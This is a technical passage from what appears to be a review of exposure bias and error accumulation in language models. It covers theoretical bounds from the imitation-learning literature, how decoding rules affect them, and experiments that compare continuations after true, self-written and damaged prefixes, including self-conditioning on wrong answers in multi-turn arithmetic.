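Bachmann and Nagarajan state the conditions under which a model's chance of getting all $n$ tokens of a response right is about $(1-e)^n$. The prompt must have exactly one correct response, so that a single wrong token makes the whole text wrong. The probability of picking a wrong token, given that all the tokens before it are correct, must also stay at about $e$ throughout the text. The formula then follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the chances of staying correct at each position. The errors don't have to be independent, though people often add that condition, because the text has already failed after the first wrong token and later errors cannot change the result.

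A falling error rate can change the result completely. If the rate at position $t$ were $0.01/t^2$, about 98% of texts would be correct at any length. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose something in between. They separate $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

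Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens depended on distant context. If only those tokens can be wrong, and each has a 1% chance of error, a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 places where an error can occur and a 40% chance of being correct. With a constant share of 9%, the chance of a correct text still decays exponentially with length, but about eleven times more slowly. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize but do not measure. They describe their framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation".

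They also point to the success of majority voting, in which a model solves a problem several times and its most common answer is used. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because voting can work even if the simple formula is right. If 37% of the answers are correct and the rest are spread over many different wrong answers, the correct one is usually the most common.

Whether one wrong token spoils a text depends on the task. A wrong digit in a sum usually spoils the answer, but a model that has given the wrong ferry time can write "no, that was the winter timetable" and carry on. Suppose a text has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 10% chance of returning at each token. After 100 tokens, only 37% of texts have never gone off track, but about 91% are on track at that point, and this share doesn't fall further as the texts get longer.

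An ordinary sampler cannot delete a token, so any correction has to come later in the text. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a sampler that can redraw tokens it has already placed. It uses a model that has also learned to predict a token from the text before it and the token after it. Since a token is easier to predict when the next one is known, the overall error is smaller than with ordinary sampling under certain conditions, though the method takes more computation. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program around the model could also detect errors and backtrack. The formula therefore describes a weakness in one way of running a model, and the model may still have learned the task well.

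### The bound that grows with the square of the length

Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act from recordings of an expert, gives a more careful version of the argument. For example, if a self-driving car trained on recordings of a human driver drifts towards the edge of the road, it reaches positions that the recordings barely cover, because the human stayed in the lane. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is equivalent to the simplest imitation learning method, behavior cloning, with the prefix as the situation and the next token as the action.

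The bound counts the expected number of wrong tokens in a text of $T$ tokens. Assume that the expert always has one right token. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the model picks a different one at step $t$ after a correct prefix, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. The chance that the model has left the expert's path before step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$. In the worst case, every token after that is wrong. The chance of a wrong token at step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, and adding up the steps gives

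$$\text{expected wrong tokens} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\varepsilon_s \;\le\; T\sum_{s=1}^{T}\varepsilon_s \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces this analysis to Ross and Bagnell (2010), who also found a three-state problem in which errors do grow quadratically. Arora and colleagues apply the analysis to language and place the total regret, which is the model's loss beyond the expert's, between $T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$.

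With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $T$ = 100, the range is 0.1 to 10 wrong tokens per text. If the error rate is the same at every step and every token after the first mistake is wrong, the expected number is 4.9. It reaches 10 only if all the first mistakes come at the first token and the model never recovers, for example because it falls into a loop. The model then gets all 100 tokens wrong in 10% of texts. If each mistake leads to only five wrong tokens before the model recovers, the expected number is about 0.5, and it grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

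Arora and colleagues obtain the lower end, $T\varepsilon$, by assuming that errors do not accumulate, but a model could do better than that on its own text. For example, if it makes most of its errors on difficult topics and rarely raises such topics itself, it will make fewer errors on prefixes it wrote than on human-written ones.

Their upper end also has a gap, because its derivation is valid only if the loss per wrong token is at most 1. Arora and colleagues measure loss by the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which has no upper limit. The square law therefore holds for the number of wrong tokens but not strictly for their measure, although they found near-quadratic growth in experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

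### What a low training loss guarantees

A different calculation leads to a more optimistic result. Let $P$ be the distribution of true texts and $Q$ the model's distribution. By the chain rule, the logarithm of $P(w)/Q(w)$ for a whole text is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Averaging over true texts gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

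The left side is the divergence between distributions over whole texts, while the right side involves only predictions of single tokens after true prefixes, which teacher forcing trains. The expected training loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the true texts, which no model can reduce. Teacher forcing therefore minimizes the whole-text divergence, although the model is never given its own output during training.

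Suppose the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by $\varepsilon$ nats per token (nats are the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Here $\varepsilon$ measures excess loss, not a rate of wrong tokens. The divergence over the whole text is then $T\varepsilon$, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into a bound on the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{T\varepsilon}{2}}$$

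Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $T$ = 100, it is at most 0.22, so if 90% of the true texts are coherent, at least 68% of the model's texts are too. This bound already includes all the harm from self-written prefixes. A model with a small total divergence might write nonsense after a prefix that is rare in true texts, but it rarely produces such prefixes.

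The bound grows with the square root of the length and reaches 1, where it no longer rules anything out, at 2,000 tokens in this example. An excess of only 0.001 nats is also hard to achieve. In the earlier example, "The ferry leaves at" continues with "noon" (0.50), "six" (0.30), "dawn" (0.15) or "least" (0.05), and even a perfect model has an average loss of 1.14 nats at this point. A model that gives "noon" 0.45 and "least" 0.10, with the other two probabilities unchanged, has an excess of 0.018 nats, which is eighteen times as large. For real text the entropy is unknown, so the excess cannot be calculated from a model's training loss alone.

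If the model's next-token distribution is within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ of the true one, on average over true prefixes, the distance between the distributions of whole texts of $T$ tokens is at most $T\varepsilon$, so it cannot grow with the square of the length. This follows from replacing the true source with the model one token at a time, starting from the last, because each replacement adds at most $\varepsilon$. *Backtracking When It Strays* claims that this distance can grow with the square of the length when a student model learns from a teacher's text, but the claim rests on a looser calculation over the student's own prefixes. In the bound on wrong tokens, one factor of $T$ comes from the chance of a first error and the other from the number of tokens that may be wrong afterwards. A fixed-scale score for the whole text involves only the first factor.

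### What happens to the guarantee when decoding or prompts change

The calculation applies only to plain sampling at temperature 1, which draws texts from $Q$. Any other decoding rule draws from a different distribution, which training did not fit to the data.

Greedy decoding can produce a large error even when the model has none. Suppose a model is perfect, so that $\varepsilon = 0$ and plain sampling reproduces the true distribution exactly. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.5 at every step of a 100-token text, greedy decoding always writes the same text, which has a probability of only $0.5^{100}$ under the true distribution. The total variation distance between the greedy output and the true distribution is therefore almost 1.

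At temperature 2, the perfect model's probabilities in the ferry example diverge from the true ones by 0.053 nats for one token, and a hundred such tokens would make the bound useless. Top-p sampling with $p$ = 0.9 removes "least", which makes the divergence infinite because a true continuation now has a probability of zero. If truncation removes 5% of the true probability at every step, it makes more than 99% of true 100-token texts impossible to generate.

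Output can be good even when it is far from human text. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to a sum, and that answer may be correct. Truncation may remove more errors than good continuations. The theory provides no guarantee for these decoding rules, so only experiments can show how well they work. The same applies to models after reinforcement learning, because this training does not fit $Q$ to a body of text.

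A change in prompts weakens the guarantee more gradually. Suppose the right answers to each prompt stay the same, but some prompts become up to $C$ times more common than in training. The divergence is never negative for any prompt, so its average can grow by a factor of at most $C$:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\frac{C\,T\varepsilon}{2}}$$

With $C$ = 20, the bound in the example rises from 0.22 to 1. The divergence can actually grow by this full factor of 20. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 5% of the training data and accounts for all of the excess loss. The model then has an excess loss of 0.02 nats per token on those prompts and none on the rest. If a company sends only those prompts, the divergence over 100 tokens is 2 nats instead of 0.1. Another standard inequality, which is tighter for large divergences, gives a distance of at most 0.93, which is hardly more useful. For a kind of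 prompt that never occurs in training, $C$ is infinite and there is no bound.

Bounds on exposure bias need a similar condition. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* bounds this bias by a weighted average of the student's deviations on the teacher's prefixes plus a quadratic term. To control the quadratic term, it assumes that the teacher's text covers the prefixes that would arise as behavior shifts from the teacher's to the student's. This assumption is plausible when training keeps the student close to the teacher, but less so when the student has drifted far away.

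### When longer texts need no extra training data

The bound $\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$ still grows with length if $\varepsilon$ is fixed. Foster and colleagues show that $\varepsilon$ need not be fixed, because a longer training text contains more information about the model's parameters.

Their analysis assumes that the $n$ training texts are independent samples from the expert, that the class of possible models contains the expert's distribution exactly, and that training finds the model with the lowest log loss in that class. For a finite class $\Pi$, the resulting model satisfies, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

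$$D_H^2(P,Q) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_w\big(\sqrt{P(w)}-\sqrt{Q(w)}\big)^2$$

$D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions over whole texts, and it lies between 0 and 2. The right-hand side can depend on the length only through $\log|\Pi|$, which measures the size of the class. This term would grow in proportion to the length if every position had its own parameters, but it need not grow if a model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do.

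This distance gives a bound on the loss of score. If the expert always has one right token, the loss is at most $4R\,D_H^2$, where $R$ is the range of the total score. The proof uses the event that the model and the expert disagree somewhere in a text. This event is equally likely in the model's text and in the expert's, because the two texts are identical up to the first disagreement. The model's errors on the expert's prefixes therefore determine how often it will depart from the expert's text, without an extra factor for length.

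Natural language usually allows several continuations. Foster and colleagues prove a bound for this case too, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of training texts. The effect of length then depends on the score. For a model with shared parameters, the number of training texts needed to keep the total loss of score below a fixed level grows as follows:

| | Whole text scored on a fixed scale | Up to one point per token |
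|---|---|---|
| One right continuation | Does not grow with length | In proportion to length |
| Several right continuations | Does not grow with length | With the square of length |

The quadratic growth in the bottom right cell is unavoidable in general, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do after its own mistakes. The growth becomes linear if a single choice can change the expected total by only a limited amount when the expert takes over afterwards, which is another form of recovery.

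These results describe how error changes with length but do not predict its size for a real model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a class with a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion. In the case with one right continuation, such a network would need nearly 90 billion training texts before the bound ruled out even the worst possible score.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate expert networks of the same design, so that the class contained the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with the total score on a fixed scale, the loss of score did not noticeably increase with episode length. In a small language task, where the model had to close three kinds of brackets in the correct order, the loss did increase with length. The expert's weights suggested that longer bracket sequences also required a more complex network. Loss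 can therefore increase with the length of a text because the task gets harder, even if errors do not build up.

### When no available model fits the data

Real text probably does not match any model in the class exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this case, known as misspecification, and find that growth with length returns. They compare the trained model with the best one in the class:

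$$D_H^2(P,Q) \le C_{\text{apx}}\cdot\min_{Q'\in\Pi}D_H^2(P,Q') + \text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

The approximation factor $C_{\text{apx}}$ would ideally be a constant, but for next-token training with log loss, it can grow at least in proportion to the text length $H$, even with unlimited data and well-behaved models.

An artificial example shows why. Suppose the class contains only two models and texts have 1,000 tokens. Model A is perfect on 99% of prompts, but on the rest it gives every true token only 37% of its proper probability, an excess loss of 1 nat per token. Model B has an excess loss of 0.009 nats at every token of every text. A's excess loss averages 0.01 nats per token over all prompts, so training selects B. Yet A's total variation distance from the true texts is at most 0.01, while B's errors add up over 1,000 tokens to a distance of about 0.9 or more. A has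 the higher loss because log loss penalizes its failures at every token of a bad text, even though each bad text counts only once towards the distance.

The bound $\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$ still holds here, but the excess loss no longer falls towards zero with more data, so $T\varepsilon$ keeps growing with the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on $C_{\text{apx}}$. If no token's true probability is more than $W$ times the probability that any model in the class gives it, $C_{\text{apx}}$ is at most of the order of $H\log W/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. A modified training procedure, which fits several models on separate parts of the data and selects among them, removes the factor $1/\delta$ but not the factor $H$.

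One method from statistics avoids this growth and achieves a constant $C_{\text{apx}}$. It compares models in pairs on whole texts and replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, so no single text can dominate the comparison. However, it requires an optimization that is impractical for large classes of models. Any method that builds its model from separate losses at each position can still produce growth in proportion to $H$. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof uses a class of models with separate parameters for every position, and the best model in that class is only $2^{-H}$ away from the truth. Even $H$ times that distance is negligible for long texts.

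The computational limit concerns a simplified family, autoregressive linear models, in which the scores for the next token are weighted sums of $d$ fixed features. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that a problem from cryptography, learning parities with noise, is hard. In that problem, a hidden selection of bits determines whether each label is odd or even, random errors flip some labels, and the solver must detect the pattern. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm that learns only from sample texts can guarantee

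$$C_{\text{apx}} \le e^{(\log\max(d,H))^{1-c}}$$

for any fixed $c > 0$, even with only two possible tokens and bounded scores. The expression grows more slowly than any power of $H$, so the theorem rules out a constant factor but leaves open whether an efficient method could achieve, say, $\sqrt{H}$. It does not apply when the learner can see the true next-token probabilities, as a student model may in distillation. For two possible tokens, they also found a way to trade computing time for accuracy. Their algorithm learns blocks of $K$ tokens at once and reduces the factor to about $H/K$, but its cost rises exponentially with $K$.

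### A hard first step that training never teaches

All of these bounds assume a given amount of error after true prefixes. In the star-graph task described earlier, that error is already large, because the model learns to look up each node from the one before it and never learns which of the $d$ paths from the center leads to the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

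They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. All the graphs in an experiment had the same number and length of paths, with node labels drawn from 100 values. The networks reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs, but on new graphs they found the right path only about one time in $d$, the rate expected from picking a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the target, so they had learned to follow a path but not how to choose the right one.

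Two changes to the training support this explanation. In the first, the networks wrote the path backwards, from the target to the center. Every node has only one edge leading inwards, so there is no difficult choice, and even networks trained from scratch solved the task. In the second, identical placeholder tokens replaced the true answer in the input during training, which made the shortcut impossible. On some of the easier graphs, the networks then learned the whole task, starting from the end of the path, but on most graphs they failed to fit even the training data.

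Bachmann and Nagarajan also argue that the first step is hard to learn once the model has learned the shortcut, because only one token in each answer still provides a useful signal. If a solution combines $l$ operations, each from a set of $m$ candidates, and a single wrong operation makes the first token wrong, then a partly correct combination gives the learner no signal, and it may have to search $m^l$ combinations. For ten candidates and five operations, that is 100,000 combinations.

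Unlike a gradual build-up of errors, this failure does not get worse along the path. The total variation bound still holds, but it allows a large distance. With five paths, a model that guesses has an excess loss of $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ nats for the whole answer, so the bound is 0.90, and the actual distance is 0.8. The average loss can be very low even when the model fails at the one token that matters. If the path had 1,000 nodes, the average excess would be only 0.0016 nats per token, and 80% of the answers would still be wrong.

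Later work accepts the basic finding but draws narrower conclusions from it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that hiding the answer did not work consistently, but treats the partial success as further evidence against teacher forcing. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that models of the usual design can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in learning it, and calls it an open question whether teacher forcing can teach the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem occurs in story writing, where an author may need to plan the backstory before writing the opening conflict, but they say this conjecture is hard to test.

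## Experiments that give models true, self-written and damaged text to continue

The bounds on error accumulation allow total error to grow in proportion to the length of a text or with its square, so they don't determine how much self-written text harms a real model's output. Researchers measure this by changing only the prefix, keeping the model and decoding rule fixed, and comparing what the model writes next. If exposure bias does harm, the continuation should be better after human text than after the model's own, and if the harm builds up, this difference should grow with the length of the prefix.

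### True and self-written prefixes

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* with a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a small network of the same general type as today's models. They trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia. Each test started with a 20-word prompt from an article. The next 20 to 100 words were either the article's real continuation or text the model had written by plain sampling. The model then wrote another 20 words, and the researchers scored only those.

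Their main automatic score was BLEU, which measures how many of the short word sequences in a text also occur in a set of human texts. To have enough human texts for comparison, they trained the model on half of the collection and set the other half aside. They divided the score after true passages by the score after self-written ones, so a ratio above 1 means self-written text lowered the score.

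The BLEU ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 at every length, no further from 1 than the random variation between runs. The largest effect was in backward BLEU, which reverses the comparison to measure how much of the variety in human text the model reproduces. Its ratio rose from 1.002 after 20 words to 1.010 after 100. He and colleagues conclude that the harm is limited and does not build up. That is a fair conclusion about quality, but the loss of variety did grow slightly, and 100 words is too short a range to tell whether it would keep growing.

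BLEU compares the output with human texts in general, so it cannot detect a continuation that doesn't fit its prefix. A second measure compares the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones. Because nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, the researchers made an artificial truth. They treated a 16-layer model as the source of all text, sampled a training set from it, and trained a 4-layer model on that set. With $P$ for the source, $Q$ for the smaller model and $d$ for a distance between two distributions, the ratio is

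$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim Q}\big[d\big(P(\cdot\mid w_{<t}),\,Q(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim P}\big[d\big(P(\cdot\mid w_{<t}),\,Q(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\big)\big]}$$

The ratio's numerator averages over the smaller model's own text and its denominator over the source's text. With total variation distance, the ratio was between 1.000 and 1.010. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, it was between 1.009 and 1.027. Neither ratio increased with length.

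Even after true text, the smaller model's next-word distribution differed from the source's by a total variation distance of about 0.3, and self-written text added at most 0.003. Ordinary prediction error was about a hundred times larger than the effect of self-written text, which fits Schmidt's view that the underlying problem is a failure to generalize.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, also rated 250 continuations per condition on a scale from 0 to 5. They rated the quality of each continuation before they saw the preceding text, and then its consistency with that text:

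| Length of passage | Quality after true text | Quality after self-written text | Consistency with true text | Consistency with self-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 words | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 words | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The quality ratings hardly differ. The gap in consistency is about 3% and doesn't grow with length. Part of it probably arises because the self-written passages are muddled, which makes them hard to continue consistently. Repeating the test with top-k sampling ($k$ = 40) shrank the consistency gap to between 0 and 0.06 points.

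A ratio close to 1 does not mean a model writes well. He et al. note that a model which ignores all preceding text would easily pass their test. They also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing, and found that its predictions were mostly better after its own text than after true text. Yet its developers acknowledge that it generates worse text than ordinary models.

### Damaged text and recovery

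The ratios could also be small because the model pays little attention to its prefix. To check this, He and colleagues shuffled the words of the true text and compared the results with those for intact text:

| Text given to the model | BLEU ratio | Next-word divergence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 0.998 to 1.003 | 1.009 to 1.027 |
| True, with the words shuffled | 1.059 to 1.112 | 1.869 to 1.926 |

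Shuffling the text increased the divergence from the source's predictions by a factor of about 1.88 at most lengths. Replacing 30% of the words with random ones lowered BLEU by around 10%. The model is therefore sensitive to bad prefixes, but its own text is not bad enough to make its output much worse.

The BLEU ratios for shuffled text are much closer to 1 than the divergence ratios. One reason may be that divergence measures only the next word, while BLEU covers the next 20 words, during which the model may recover. The researchers tested for recovery by letting the model write a stretch of text after the damaged passage and scoring only what came after that stretch. The harm shrank as the stretch got longer. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it prevents the model's own errors from building up.

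In one example, the model received 120 shuffled words from an article about an air force officer named Headlam. It continued with an ordinary sentence in which another officer "replaced Headlam in October 1942". The sentence was grammatical and on topic, but none of the scores measured whether such statements were true. Recovery from shuffled text is also weak evidence that a model would recover from its own factual mistakes, because a fluent but false statement, unlike shuffled words, gives the model no sign that anything is wrong.

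A small follow-up experiment in translation had a similar result. The researchers gave the model a German sentence meaning "as soon as the judge saw me" and forced its English output to begin with the random words "still take open". The model continued with "action as the judge saw me". After a bad start, a translation model can still use the source sentence, which stays in the prompt throughout.

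### Accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about exposure bias. They gave the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from WikiText-103 and let it continue each text to a length of up to 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on WikiText-103 as a stand-in for the true distribution.

At each position, they measured the KL divergence of the tested model's next-token distribution from the stand-in's. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average divergence per token after true prefixes and $R$ the total divergence over $T$ tokens after prefixes that the model wrote itself. If self-written text did no extra harm, $R$ would equal $T\varepsilon$. The excess error is therefore

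$$\text{excess} = \frac{R - T\varepsilon}{T\varepsilon}$$

They also counted how many four-token sequences repeated earlier ones and how many different tokens appeared in the output:

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 81% | 10,966 |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% | 7,833 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% | 22,582 |
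| Temperature 1 | 39% | 19% | 23,729 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% | 26,251 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% | 25,225 |
| Human text | – | 3% | 28,739 |

The excess grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so Arora and colleagues describe the total error's growth as near-quadratic. The quadratic part is small, however. If the 61% for greedy decoding refers to the full 512 tokens, the total error was 1.6 times $T\varepsilon$, the error without any accumulation, whereas the worst case, $T^2\varepsilon$, would be 512 times $T\varepsilon$.

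They also tested whether perplexity captures the accumulated error. The logarithm of the perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token after true prefixes, which is expected because the two quantities differ only by a constant in theory. Its correlation with the error per token after self-written prefixes was only 0.40, so perplexity on human text poorly predicts how this model's error grows over its own text. Since the correlations compare different text lengths, they don't show that perplexity would also fail to predict which of two models writes better.

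### Why the two studies disagree

The decoding rules explain part of the difference. He et al. used plain sampling and top-k, while the largest excess errors in GPT-2 came from greedy decoding and beam search.

He and colleagues give an artificial example in which a model's errors are larger after its own text than after true text. Suppose a language has only two words, A and B, and all four two-word texts are equally common. A model gives the correct probabilities after B, but after A it gives another A a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, a total variation distance of 0.4. Half of the true texts start with A, so the average distance after true prefixes is 0.2. If the model starts 90% of its own texts with A, the average after its own prefixes is 0.36, which is 1.8 times the average after true prefixes.

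He and colleagues consider teacher forcing unlikely to produce such a model. If the model predicts better after B, its training data probably contained more texts that start with B, so it should also start with B more often. This argument is plausible for plain sampling but fails for greedy decoding. A model that gives A a first-word probability of only 0.51 would then start with A every time, and the ratio would rise to 2. A decoding rule can thus lead a model to the prefixes it handles worst, even if it has learned from training roughly how common each prefix is.

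Arora and colleagues argue that because the decoding rule does not affect the error after true prefixes, the differences in quality between rules must come from accumulated error rather than from the model or its training. But the decoding rule also determines which prefixes the model generates and then continues. Even a perfect model would write unnatural text under greedy decoding, so a large excess error under that rule is weak evidence that teacher forcing is the cause.

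Another weakness is the stand-in for the true distribution, a GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia. It only approximates human writing, whereas in the artificial setting of He and colleagues the source's probabilities are the truth by definition. The stand-in's predictions may be especially unreliable after the repetitive text that greedy decoding produces. The tested GPT-2 was not trained further on WikiText-103, so its continuations may drift from the style of Wikipedia towards general web text. The two models may then disagree more, and some of the excess error could come from this difference in training data. The texts were also about four times as long as those in the earlier study, so more error could have accumulated.

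The excess error was 39% at temperature 1 but only 25% at temperature 1.2. This is puzzling because sampling at temperature 1 draws from the distribution that training fits to the data, so it should produce the most natural prefixes. Arora and colleagues suspect that a reasonable amount of randomness keeps the model from choosing the most likely token each time, which prevents it from drifting into degenerate text.

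Their results may have another explanation. Plain sampling should give more variety than top-k sampling from the same distribution, but in their table the text at temperature 1 had fewer different tokens and more repetition than the text from top-k with $k$ = 100. The software may have applied a stricter truncation rule by default, as llama.cpp does. In that case, the runs at temperature 1 were less random than plain sampling, and raising the temperature to 1.2 may have brought the text closer to what the model had learned. The table would also contain no result for plain sampling, the condition He and colleagues mainly used.

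The measure also does not assess the quality of the sampled tokens. It compares the two models' predictions after each prefix, so a misplaced word increases the error only if their predictions differ more after it. Sampling at a high temperature can therefore produce bad text with a low excess error.

### Translation and repetition

Prefix swapping is less reliable for tasks that allow few correct answers, because a true prefix reveals part of the answer. He et al. give the example of a German sentence with the reference translation "It is impossible for us to do that". A model that receives "It is" can more easily guess the rest. Without that prefix, it might write "We can't just do that", which is also correct but gets a low score because it shares few words with the reference. The comparison would then greatly exaggerate the harm from self-written text. A fair test would need a new reference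 translation for each beginning that the model writes.

Translation may nevertheless be more vulnerable than open-ended writing when the input is unfamiliar. In 2020, Wang and Sennrich linked exposure bias to hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source sentence, in texts from outside the training domain. This may be because an unfamiliar source gives the model less guidance, so it relies more on the words it has already written. Arora and colleagues object that Wang and Sennrich did not formally analyze exposure bias or show a direct empirical link. If the link exists, a change in prompts can make a model more sensitive to its own errors, and tests on familiar text would underestimate the risk.

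Exposure bias may also contribute to loops. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) examined the text GPT-2 writes under greedy decoding before it starts to repeat itself. They report that people could tell this text from real text with 78% accuracy, so it had become unnatural before the loop began. They also inspected the network's internal states and concluded that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. The human test alone cannot establish this, because greedy decoding itself could have made the text unnatural.

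### Wrong answers in a model's own history

All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and most scored how natural a text was. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models on a task with exact answers. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model has all the rules from the start, unlike in conversations where a user reveals the task in parts.

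The models came from two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right in the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance of having made no mistakes would fall below 50% only after about 69 turns.

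Carrying a wrong total forward does not explain this decline in accuracy per turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. For example, if the true total is 30 but the model has reported 31, and the next number is −12, 19 counts as correct. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation went on. They report that temperature did not affect the trends.

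The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length explains some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect they call self-conditioning.

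Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in those histories. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Self-conditioning could make a model fail because it predicts well. A text that contains many wrong sums is likely to contain more, so a good predictor should expect another wrong sum. In exposure bias as researchers first described it, by contrast, the model predicts badly because its own text is unlike its training data. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is connected to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. This ability improves as models get larger.

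This may also explain why the two prefix experiments seem to conflict. He and colleagues measured how closely a model's predictions matched the source's after the same prefix. If the source would also continue a faulty text with more faults, a model that does the same gets a perfect score. Sinha and colleagues scored the answers on whether the arithmetic was correct, so continuing with more faults counted as failure. A model can therefore return to fluent text after a mistake, as Transformer-XL did, and still be more likely to make another mistake.

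Models trained to reason before they answer did not show the effect. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 in thinking mode, which is trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. They also note that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model handle each turn separately. In the reasoning they inspected, the model did not refer back to its earlier answers. The tests did not vary the training and the removal independently, so they cannot show which matters more.

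Ordinary models without such training still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even when told to work step by step. The artificial answers might have conflicted with the reasoning in the history, so the researchers also generated matching reasoning with a program, and the effect remained.

The researchers then tried three remedies that need no retraining:

- They removed old turns and kept only the most recent ones. This clearly improved the accuracy of Gemma3-12B, but it works only because the task requires nothing from the past except the last total.
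- They asked the model to check its previous total before each new turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled the space available for the conversation sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
- They sampled several answers per turn and took the most common one, which helped only slightly.

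The tests with artificial errors covered only open-weight models. Closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested on a different task, adding many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. These results measure how long a task a model can complete in one turn, not how it responds to its own earlier wrong answers.

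To look for the effect in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They judged that failures similar to self-conditioning made up roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one WebShop failure, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that the percentages depend on subjective judgments. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it misunderstood the task from the start, and only a rerun with a corrected history could rule that out.

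## Tests with the likeliest words chosen: repetition and loops

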